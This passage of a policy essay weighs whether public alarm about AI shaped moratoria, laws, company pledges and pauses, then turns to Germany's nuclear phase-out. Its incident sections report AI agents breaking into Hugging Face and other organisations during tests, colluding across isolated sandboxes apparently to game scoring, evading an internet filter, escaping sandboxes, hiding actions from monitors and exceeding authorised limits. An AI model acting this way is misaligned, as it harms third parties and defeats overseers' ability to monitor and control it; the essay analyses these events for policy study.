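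Other estimates are much larger. One investment adviser told CBS News that Hinojosa's victory could stall 13 gigawatts in Texas alone, and Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora* cites a Goldman Sachs analysis estimating that moratoria could delay up to 45% of planned American data centres. But these figures count planned projects, and many planned projects are never built. The queue to connect to the Texas grid stands at 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and the state's chief utility regulator has said that a lot of it will never arrive. In early October, Goldman itself forecast that opposition would have little effect before 2028, according to CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite opposition*.

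None of these forecasts is about frontier training, but they can be roughly converted into delays to it. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith cites, they would make up for a 4% shortage in about two weeks. A federal freeze would cause a much longer delay. Goldman expects the country to have 90 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2027, and Rystad expects 177 two years later. If a freeze held capacity at 90, then by the end of 2029 laboratories would have about half the computing power they would otherwise have had, and the delay would be about eight months and growing. This estimate mixes two firms' forecasts and, like the earlier one for a chatbot law, assumes that research on algorithms continues at the same speed.

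Both figures also depend on laboratories sharing the shortage equally with everyone else who rents computing power, which they probably won't. When supply falls, prices rise, and a start-up or a hospital is likely to give up its capacity before OpenAI does. The New Republic's *If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?* similarly argues that a limited supply would leave only the largest firms able to pay. New charges could have the same effect. From January, Virginia will require companies that reserve grid capacity to put up as much as $1.5 million per megawatt in security. A one-gigawatt campus would need up to $1.5 billion, which a speculative builder may not have.

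The largest training sites were already safe from the pauses. In *Five AI Data Centers Will Hit 1 GW in 2026* (late 2025), the research group Epoch AI named five campuses likely to reach a gigawatt during 2026, one each for Anthropic, xAI, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. None is in New York. OpenAI's is in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings by September. Kern's *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (2026) reports Epoch's estimate that the last two came online around 1 November, in the middle of both pauses, though Oracle has not confirmed this.

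### Whether the work would move

Developers can respond to a ban by building in a neighbouring state. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the data centre operator Digital Realty made this point when New York announced its pause. The AI Now Institute, which supports moratoria, accepts the point too, and its *Bans and Moratoriums* gives it as a reason for the federal government to act.

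Training is easier to move than most of the business because no customers are waiting for a reply. A chatbot has to answer quickly, so it helps to have the computers near its users. Stanislav Kazanov, who works for a software consultancy, told Sunnucks that companies would first try friendlier states, federal land and campuses with their own power, and would then be more likely to send training abroad than services. They might not need one enormous site either. Developers can split training between several data centres, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, although this is less efficient because the chips spend longer waiting for each other.

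So far there is more evidence of plans to move than of actual moves. Google's parent company announced a $15 billion programme in Malaysia the day after the elections, but it must have been preparing that for some time. If training did move abroad, it would be harder for American regulators to inspect, and a foreign government or a thief might be able to access the models more easily. That could make the catastrophic risk greater than if training stayed in Texas.

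Critics also argue that moratoria help China. Lacalle (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing’s Biggest Gift*, says the United States is creating its own shortage while China builds data centres in half the time. But by his figures, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so a 4% shortfall would leave the American lead almost intact. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese laboratories six to seven months behind, or 13 to 14 months if they could not learn from American models. Slower American progress would therefore slow them too. The analysis concludes that limits on computing power would use up some of the lead but probably not all of it.

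A threshold in megawatts treats careful and careless developers alike, which is better than a law that singles out firms with safety teams, though it favours companies that have already built. Texas ran its pause less neutrally. The state published no standard that projects had to meet, and K&L Gates' *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* (2026) warned that two similar projects might get opposite answers without their developers knowing why. The first permit after the pause seems to have gone to SpaceX, which also makes the Grok models, for its $24 billion project at Starbase. There is no evidence of favouritism, but the process did not consider how safely a company develops AI.

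### Safety advocates on moratoria

People who worry about catastrophic risk disagree about whether to join campaigns against data centres. Opponents think joining would use up political goodwill that the field will need later. They would rather explain to legislators how frontier models could help somebody make a biological weapon, and build a bipartisan coalition. Others point out that a shortage of new data centres does not stop a laboratory from improving its existing models, for instance with further training after the first, most expensive stage.

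The blogger Andy Masley takes a middle position, which he calls speculative. He thinks the backlash is a good chance to get many more people thinking seriously about AI, but is unlikely to make AI safer by itself. He also objects to the bad statistics behind much of it, and thinks safety advocates should not repeat them even when they help the cause. This seems right even on tactical grounds, because the AI safety field's influence depends a good deal on experts and officials trusting its numbers.

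AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* calls for a temporary national pause to give states and utility regulators time to write rules. It focuses on power bills, air and water, but a safety advocate could use the same argument, because advanced AI depends on a few very large, visible buildings that need permission to open, and governments can attach conditions to that permission. One proposal from within the effective altruism movement would require the operator of any very large site to disclose whether it will train frontier models there, who its main customers are, what security it has and how it would shut the site down in an emergency.

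The Texas audit suggests this could work. Its questions cover ownership, tax breaks, power and water, and 93% of the 465 projects ERCOT contacted had answered by early November. A question about frontier training would have been very easy to add and might have done more for safety than the pause, although an operator could still move to a state where officials don't ask. The think tank Brookings likewise argues that moratoria are no substitute for oversight.

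### Chatbots, images and dismissals

Other campaigns have targeted particular uses of AI. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and to remind children at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Families can sue a company that violates it. Illinois barred companies from offering therapy by AI in 2025, with fines of up to $10,000. These laws address a real danger to vulnerable people, though it is too early to know how many they protect. The Illinois ban also removes an option for people who can't afford a human therapist, and it probably doesn't cover the general chatbots that many of them confide in, because the makers don't sell those as therapy.

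The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint, whereas victims once had to ask each website and hope it agreed. The law does less to stop people from making the images, because anyone with a free image model and a decent home computer can do so in private. Public anger has occasionally reached a careless frontier developer, however. In January 2026, xAI restricted Grok's photo editing after users filled X with sexualised pictures of real women.

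Bans on dismissal by AI alone are mostly about fairness at work. The European Union's 2024 directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a driver or courier who works through an app. This gives the worker somebody to appeal to, but its value depends on how much attention that person pays. A manager who has a minute for each of 200 recommendations will probably approve nearly all of them. In 2025, California's legislature passed a broader ban covering ordinary employees, but the governor vetoed it.

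The table applies the four questions to these restrictions and to the state pauses on data centres.

| Restriction | Reaches the most capable models | Reaches training and internal use | Binds careless firms equally | Hard to escape by moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State pauses on new data centres | Slightly | Slightly | Mostly, though it favours existing sites | No |
| Rules for companion and therapy chatbots | Only when companies offer them for that use | No | Yes | Yes, because the customers stay where they are |
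| Bans on AI-made intimate images | Rarely | No | Yes | No, since people can make them at home |
| Bans on dismissal by AI alone | No | No | Yes | Yes, for the same reason as chatbots |

Rules about products are harder to escape than rules about buildings, because a company that wants Californian customers has to obey Californian law wherever its computers are. A state could use the same method to regulate frontier training by making company-wide safety rules a condition of selling there. None of the laws on chatbots, images or dismissals does this. The European directive's principle that a person must make certain decisions would also matter more for catastrophic risk if applied inside a laboratory, where it could stop an AI system from approving its own internet access.

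### Where the incidents of 2026 began

The most serious known AI incidents of 2026 started in places that these restrictions do not cover. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, during a test of how well they could carry out cyberattacks. An investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

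Anthropic disclosed later that month that three of its models, one of them for internal use only, had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September an OpenAI agent got round an internet filter during a training run and asked an outside chatbot questions. In all these cases the models were in testing or training rather than serving customers. A law that applied only to public deployment would have covered none of them, even where the company was already selling the same model. A pause on new data centres would not have helped either, since the tests presumably ran on machines already installed.

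Rules on public deployment can still help prevent catastrophe. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid will most likely use a model that is on sale or free to download, and safeguards at release are a main defence against that. The incidents show that such rules leave a gap when the danger comes from the AI system itself. The ABC poll found that AI hacking secure systems was the risk most people rated as high, so the public was worried about the right danger here. But the campaigns that could use votes and permits were about other issues.

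### Threats and violence

A few people have gone beyond campaigning. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after an alleged threat from a man who had been involved with the protest group Stop AI. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's San Francisco home, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. That month somebody fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". Nobody was hurt in either attack.

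These are isolated cases, and the main protest groups reject violence. The attacks make no sense as a way to reduce catastrophic risk, since no laboratory stops training because of a fire at its chief executive's gate. They also give laboratories a reason to become more secretive, which would make it harder for outsiders to see how laboratories use AI internally. The attackers followed the same pattern of targeting whoever is most visible.

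## Whether alarm changed what laboratories and governments did

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for eleven days, shortly after it caught one of its models reaching the internet from a training run. No governor, council or ballot measure had brought about such a pause. It also covered internal use, which the campaigns against data centres and chatbots had barely affected. If public concern caused the pause, it is the best evidence so far that such concern makes AI safer. But the incident would have given OpenAI reason to stop even if nobody outside the company had been worried.

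It is hard to tell whether public alarm caused almost any of the steps laboratories and governments have taken on AI since 2023, because public opinion, staff, an incident, the fear of lawsuits and commercial interest can all push a company towards the same step. But these causes usually leave different evidence. A company reacting to an incident tends to repair whatever failed and then carry on. One worried about the public will mostly change things the public can see, after the news has come out. A company under pressure from its staff should make concessions beyond repairs. One afraid of lawsuits has reason to say little about its own faults, and one following its commercial interest will prefer steps that cost it little or slow its rivals down.

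### After the open letters

The March 2023 letter called for a six-month pause in training, but no leading laboratory paused. Instead, seven AI companies promised the White House that July that they would test models for safety before release. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December and Google DeepMind a similar document the following May. These policies list dangerous abilities to test for and the precautions a company will take if a model has them. Anthropic also pledged in its policy to pause if its safeguards became inadequate for its models' abilities.

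The timing alone does not show that the open letters led to these policies. Safety researchers had designed this kind of policy, and Anthropic thanked one group of them, now called METR, for its help. The heads of all three laboratories had also signed the extinction statement, so they might have adopted something similar even if the public had never heard of it. Public attention probably mattered more for the companies that came later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where a refusal would have been embarrassing, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies, including Meta, whose leaders had not signed the statement.

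Governments seem to have listened to experts more than to voters. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in May 2023, a few days before they signed the statement, and announced the Bletchley summit in June. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes that November. According to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the American one, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, Americans and Britons were both among those who most preferred safety to innovation, so public opinion can't easily explain the gap in funding, and a change of president explains it better.

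California offers a cleaner comparison because the same governor decided on two AI safety bills a year apart. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He signed SB 53 in September 2025. Pew's national measure of public concern was almost the same on both dates, but the bills differed. SB 1047 went beyond the annual reports MIRI described. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to submit to outside audits, and it would have let the state sue them. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Worried voters may have kept the issue on the agenda, but the burden on companies seems to have had more to do with which bill became law.

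### The pledge Anthropic dropped

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed the promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The game with two laboratories gives almost the same rule. A laboratory with a long lead gives up less advantage (*a*) by pausing, because its rival can't catch up during the pause. If *a* falls from 20 to 5 and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold for *b* falls from 0.30 to 0.15. A laboratory whose *b* is 0.20 would then pause when it was far ahead but keep going in a close race.

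Public concern was equally high when Anthropic made the promise in 2023 and when it withdrew it 29 months later, so concern can't explain the change. The new condition suggests that competition does. A cynical reading is that the pledge demanded little in 2023, when no model came near the danger it described, and that Anthropic dropped it as it became harder to keep. A kinder reading is that a pause by one careful company hands the lead to a less careful one, which is close to Shah's objection to limits that bind only the laboratories with safety teams. On either reading, a company will not keep accepting a large alignment tax that its rivals avoid. The public, though worried, had left the promise entirely to Anthropic, and no customer, voter or court could enforce it.

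Six months later Anthropic did pause some of its training, though no pledge required it to. The pause lasted weeks and followed the company's own accidents. The old promise set no limit on how long a pause could last, so Anthropic might have lost its place among the leaders by keeping it.

### The summer of 2026

The table gives the main events from July to October. Most of the dates come from the companies' own disclosures, so they show when a company says it acted.

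| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a test |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three organisations |
| 7 August | OpenAI halts internal work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, that does not meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused part of its training for two weeks |
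| 28 August | OpenAI starts its largest planned training run, which it had held back |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes a halt to outside cyber tests and a pause of several weeks in riskier training |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent gets past an internet filter, and OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its most capable models |
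| 28 September | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | Trump and six technology executives sign the White House accord |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |

Public reaction to the news can't have caused the September pause, because the pause began before the news came out. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause therefore began on 20 September, the day of the incident and about five days before the press reported it. OpenAI may still have anticipated how people would react, and a company with a calmer public might have waited longer to pause.

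OpenAI's work during those days also looks like repair. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved training and tests into offline environments, then used its strongest models to attack the barriers. According to Asianet Newsable, the agents found unknown flaws in software OpenAI used, escaped their sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the flaws and resumed training.

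Legal exposure is harder to rule out as a motive. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and each of them is a possible plaintiff. A company thinking mainly about lawsuits would probably not have published a list of ways its agents could still get out, since the list could be used against it in court. But it would have wanted the escapes to stop, so fear of lawsuits may have made the repairs quicker and more thorough.

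Nobody outside OpenAI had to agree that the repairs were good enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported that an earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Training had already been running again for three weeks when they reported, and OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October.

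The August pauses fit the same explanation. Anthropic's accidents had happened in badly configured cyber tests, and it paused external cyber tests and the training environments it considered riskier. It didn't withdraw a chatbot or stop selling pictures, which a company trying to calm the public might have done. A better test would compare laboratories that had accidents with laboratories that didn't. OpenAI and Anthropic are a poor sample because both had accidents and both had been warning about the dangers of AI for years, so either their accidents or their beliefs could have led them to pause.

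None of the pauses set a laboratory back much. In his 2022 debate, Christiano guessed that concern would delay development by three to six months even if the risks were subtle. The two training pauses whose lengths OpenAI disclosed add up to about 25 days, and the first covered only part of its training. Few rivals could have overtaken OpenAI in that time, even at full speed. The pauses therefore show that an alarmed laboratory will accept a small delay on its own, but they are weak evidence about whether it would accept a large one.

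### Staff and chief executives

Amodei's essay proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and getting governments to cooperate. Fixing a badly configured test requires none of these, so something other than the accidents must have contributed to his proposals.

Amodei's own staff may have influenced him. Employees had asked for a slower pace in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and his essay has almost the same title. Amodei and the signatories were evidently part of the same conversation, but we can't tell from the titles who persuaded whom. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who quit Anthropic over the danger of extinction, left only days before the essay appeared. His departure may have influenced the essay, though one with a three-part plan probably took longer than a few days to write. Staff may have less influence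 than the letter implies. Former employees told a British parliamentary committee that contracts, money and commercial pressure discourage people from raising concerns, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

Commercial interest is the other possibility, because a leading company gains if everybody agrees to hold their positions. Amodei committed Anthropic to the outside evaluators at once, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, but Amodei's offer to slow down depended on everyone else doing the same. A laboratory that sincerely wanted mutual safety but was not worried enough to slow down alone would make that offer, and so would one that wanted to keep its lead.

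Support for binding law is slightly better evidence of sincerity, since a law would also apply to the company that asked for it. International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) describes a second essay from November, in which Amodei set out principles for legislation, including audits, independent evaluators and ways to manage the pace of development. But large companies can often afford audits more easily than small ones, so this doesn't settle whether the support is sincere. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic backed a particular bill after its rivals had found a way around it.

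OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is much easier to explain. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Businesses don't want to give account access to an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI's lawyers don't want such an agent either. We would therefore expect the company to shelve the model on ordinary product safety grounds, even if the public were indifferent. The decision also covered public deployment, not necessarily internal use.

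Internal emails and board minutes could settle more of this question than any comparison of dates. Some may become public in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats and outside groups list AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among their subjects for congressional oversight.

### The White House

The Trump administration had begun to respond before the summer because of what frontier models could do. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model revealed alarming weaknesses in computer security. The White House prepared an order on reviewing such models and invited executives to a signing on 21 May, but Trump cancelled it. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* quotes him as saying he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

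Trump signed a narrower order on 2 June without a ceremony. It invites companies to give the government 30 days of early access to new models, down from 90 in the earlier draft, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that it does not compel companies to share anything. The details of the review were also confidential, which made it hard for voters to demand a stricter one. In September a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish them (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

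The accord of 29 September is more ambitious but also voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers. Companies monitor their models for dangerous abilities during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack into systems. An internal team checks whether this works, an outside auditor checks again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The first layer applies to internal use and addresses what went wrong in July, so those incidents clearly influenced the accord. But the accord sets no common testing method or auditor. Companies can choose their own, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

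Public opinion may explain why there was an accord at all. Trump had refused in May to slow the industry down, and in September he still dismissed guardrails. But five weeks before the midterm elections, with most voters saying AI was moving too fast, he held a public event with the country's best-known technology executives, which suggests he wanted voters to see him doing something. What the companies and the president wanted better explains the accord's terms. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed them up as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

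Trump then chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Leicht describes putting an intelligence chief in charge of AI as one sign of securitisation. But according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, which the Manhattan Project did not do.

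By December the accord's signers had added deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be much harder to tell whether the auditor saw the models that matter.

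### Congress

Congress had passed no law on frontier models by early December 2026. In mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A day later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the chance of action before the midterms essentially gone.

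The FRONTIER Act is probably the most important proposal on catastrophic risk. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and would require incident reports and independent audits. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the secretary of commerce could also suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give the government, for the first time, the power to stop training.

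The July attack can't have influenced the bill much, because most of the text must have been written before anybody knew about the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and Crowell & Moring date it to June. The incidents and the elections may have strengthened the bill since. In November Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, proposed letting stricter state laws stand and requiring audits when AI systems help build new models. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

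Overriding a veto from Trump would take two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats will have 56 senators and 259 representatives from January, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. In the same article, Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits, was more hopeful about a federal law than she had been a year before, because the public was more engaged and states were passing their own laws. She follows the negotiations closely, but it is also her job to keep up the momentum.

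Two other measures had made more progress. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the cost of data centres. Leaders of both parties also supported stricter limits on selling advanced chips to China, after a spy scandal involving Nvidia. Neither measure would change how an American laboratory tests its agents. This gives the sceptics some support in the case of Congress, which moved fastest on electricity costs and on China.

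### Laws and promises

Several governments already have binding rules, most of which they wrote before the summer of 2026.

| Measure | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety policies | Whatever the company decides | None, and the company can rewrite them |
| White House accord | Monitoring, an outside auditor, a board committee | None |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety policy, report serious incidents, send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
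| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety policy, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| European Union rules on general-purpose models | Test for and reduce the largest risks, report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A $1 million fine equals about 13 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year. The American fines are too small to make a laboratory pay for safety it would otherwise skip, so these laws will have to work mainly through disclosure. New York's legislature had passed fines ten times as high, but negotiations with the governor reduced them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their revenue, which would be $1.2 billion for the same company. In serious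 cases it can also order a model off the market, but it may have no power over a model that a company has only used internally.

SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A break-in by agents that hurts nobody, like the one in July, would probably have to qualify under another clause, about models that deceive their developers. The first wave of alarm did produce a law that covers what happens inside laboratories, but legislators wrote it with a different kind of accident in mind.

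Illinois has gone further with an audit law that lets someone other than the developer check whether a company follows its published policy. California's SB 813 would rely on state-approved private organisations to verify safety. The first draft of the bill, from 2025, would have given developers who passed some protection from lawsuits. In the game, this protection rewards careful laboratories instead of penalising them. A reward of 5 lowers the threshold for b from 0.30 to 0.25. If the checks are lenient, however, the reward also goes to laboratories that have done very little.

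Public concern more plausibly explains these laws than it explains the pauses, since legislators need votes and the companies often asked for weaker ones. The European rules are the exception, because the Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before either wave of alarm, and the law was already under way when general-purpose models were added. In the United States, the federal government has been working against the states. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, although the Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July against a ten-year ban on such laws.

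In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia wrote a bill that would have made frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. His voters may have had other reasons, but defying the White House on AI evidently didn't keep him from winning. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law, which Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were challenging in court, with a weaker one.

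### Britain

ControlAI, a London group that wants binding rules for the most powerful AI systems, has tried to persuade British legislators directly. By its own count, it has the support of more than a hundred parliamentarians, or about 7% of the roughly 1,400 members of both houses. In September more than 70 of them asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Its update on AI policy that month listed no frontier AI bill. A British government largely controls Parliament's timetable, so a hundred supporters outside the cabinet can achieve little without the government's backing.

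In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government still unable to agree on how far rules should go. Pressure from inside the state grew on 18 November, when the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of controls on training and internal use. The committee wants a bill in the next session and a regulator with the power to pause dangerous training, a power that none of the American state laws provides.

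On 30 November Burnham told MPs that the world was at a tipping point, and called for an international agreement that humans must remain in control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he had been listening to the AI Security Institute, which had briefed him by letter, and to the heads of the laboratories. He also mentioned a cyberattack that had disrupted the benefits system a week earlier, which the government believed involved AI. He didn't mention the campaign or the polls. The many MPs who had already spoken in public may still have helped, because a prime minister who talks about losing control of AI no longer sounds strange in Westminster.

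The first wave of alarm may have contributed more than the second. Sunak's government created the institute in 2023, under the name AI Safety Institute, and three years later its experts convinced a prime minister from another party that the danger was close. An institute can persuade leaders in a way that opinion polls can't, and it can keep doing so when the public is thinking about something else. But the agreement Burnham wants is not due until November 2027, he has not promised a frontier AI bill, and the institute can still examine a company's models only with the company's permission.

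## What happened when earlier technologies alarmed the public

The public has worried about AI for only a few years, too short a time to tell whether the resulting rules have saved lives. Nuclear power, genetically modified crops, spray cans and gene splicing frightened people decades ago, so it is easier to compare the harm that restrictions prevented with the harm they caused.

The effect of restricting an activity depends largely on what people do instead. Suppose a share m of the activity moves to a substitute, and each unit of the substitute does r times as much harm. Total harm falls only if mr is less than 1. If a city closes a bus route after a crash and half the passengers switch to motorbikes that are ten times as dangerous, mr is 5, so the closure leads to five times as much harm as before.

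### Germany gives up nuclear power

Germans feared reactor accidents and radioactive waste, and had protested against nuclear sites since the 1970s. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 spread fallout over much of the country. Around 2000, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed to close every reactor by 2022, but Angela Merkel's government later pushed the last closures into the 2030s. In March 2011, a tsunami caused a meltdown at Fukushima in Japan, and about 250,000 Germans protested in the following weeks. Merkel took eight older reactors offline almost at once, and by May her government had restored the 2022 deadline.

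Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power is a useful test of what public fear can do, because nothing about the reactors had changed. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) studied the ten reactors, out of 17, that closed between 2011 and 2017. They trained a machine learning model on hourly records to predict how much each power plant would produce, given demand, weather, fuel prices and other conditions. They then compared its predictions with and without the phase-out.

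On average, the phase-out removed 53.2 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal plants produced 28.5 terawatt-hours more than they otherwise would have, gas plants produced 8.3 more, and net imports rose by 10.2. Most of the remainder came from lignite, a dirtier kind of coal. The table shows the phase-out's annual cost in 2017 dollars. The rows don't quite add up because of rounding.

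| Effect of the phase-out | Cost per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage | 1.8 |
| Higher operating costs | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Less nuclear waste and accident risk | −0.2 |
| Total | 12.2 |

The first row represents about 1,100 deaths a year. Dividing the pollution and climate damage by the lost electricity gives about $200 of harm per megawatt-hour, whereas Jarvis and colleagues valued the avoided accident risk and waste at $3 per megawatt-hour. On these figures, mr is more than 60. Even if nuclear power were ten times as harmful as they assumed, mr would be between 6 and 7.

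The total cost is much less certain than the direction of the effect. Jarvis and colleagues valued a life at $7.9 million, and using the $3 million from one official estimate lowers the yearly cost to $6.4 billion. Their second method, which used air pollution monitors near the plants and counted only people living within 20 kilometres of one, gave about 540 deaths, or $4.3 billion. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* notes that the study leaves out people in neighbouring countries who breathe the same smoke, and including them would raise the estimate. The journal version of the study, *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out* (2022), puts the cost at €3 to €8 billion a year, which is the better range to use. A separate preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths since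 2011. At 1,100 a year, Germany would have reached that number in little more than five years.

A very cautious government might still accept these costs to avoid a disaster. Jarvis and colleagues calculated how likely the disaster would have to be to justify them. If keeping the reactors open longer saved $12 billion a year for 21 years, and a Fukushima-sized accident would cost $750 billion, the chance of such an accident over that time would have to be at least about one in three for closing them to save money. Using the lowest published estimate of the savings, it would have to be at least about one in ten. A study they cite found a 50% chance of an accident that large somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so its share of that risk works out to at most about a 1% chance of an accident there over 21 years.

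Supporters of the phase-out answer that Germany replaced its reactors with wind and solar power. Energy Transition's *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* (2019), written before the study came out, noted that Germany had cut emissions most in electricity, the sector where it was phasing out nuclear power. It dismissed the argument that closing coal plants first would have cut them further as "revisionist history". But any estimate of a policy's effect has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the policy. Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* explains that the new wind and solar power did fill the gap, but would have displaced coal and gas if the reactors had kept running.

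A better objection is that Germany might have built less wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors, since it raised its renewable energy target after the 2011 decision. Jarvis and colleagues tested this by assuming that the phase-out had led to an extra 30 terawatt-hours of renewable electricity a year. This lowered the estimated cost of the phase-out only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. But their comparison starts in 2010, and the anti-nuclear movement was much older. The coalition that first agreed to close the reactors also passed a law in 2000 that guaranteed high prices for solar and wind power, which helped make solar panels cheap around the world. If fear of nuclear power helped bring the Greens into government, it deserves some credit for that benefit, which the study leaves out.

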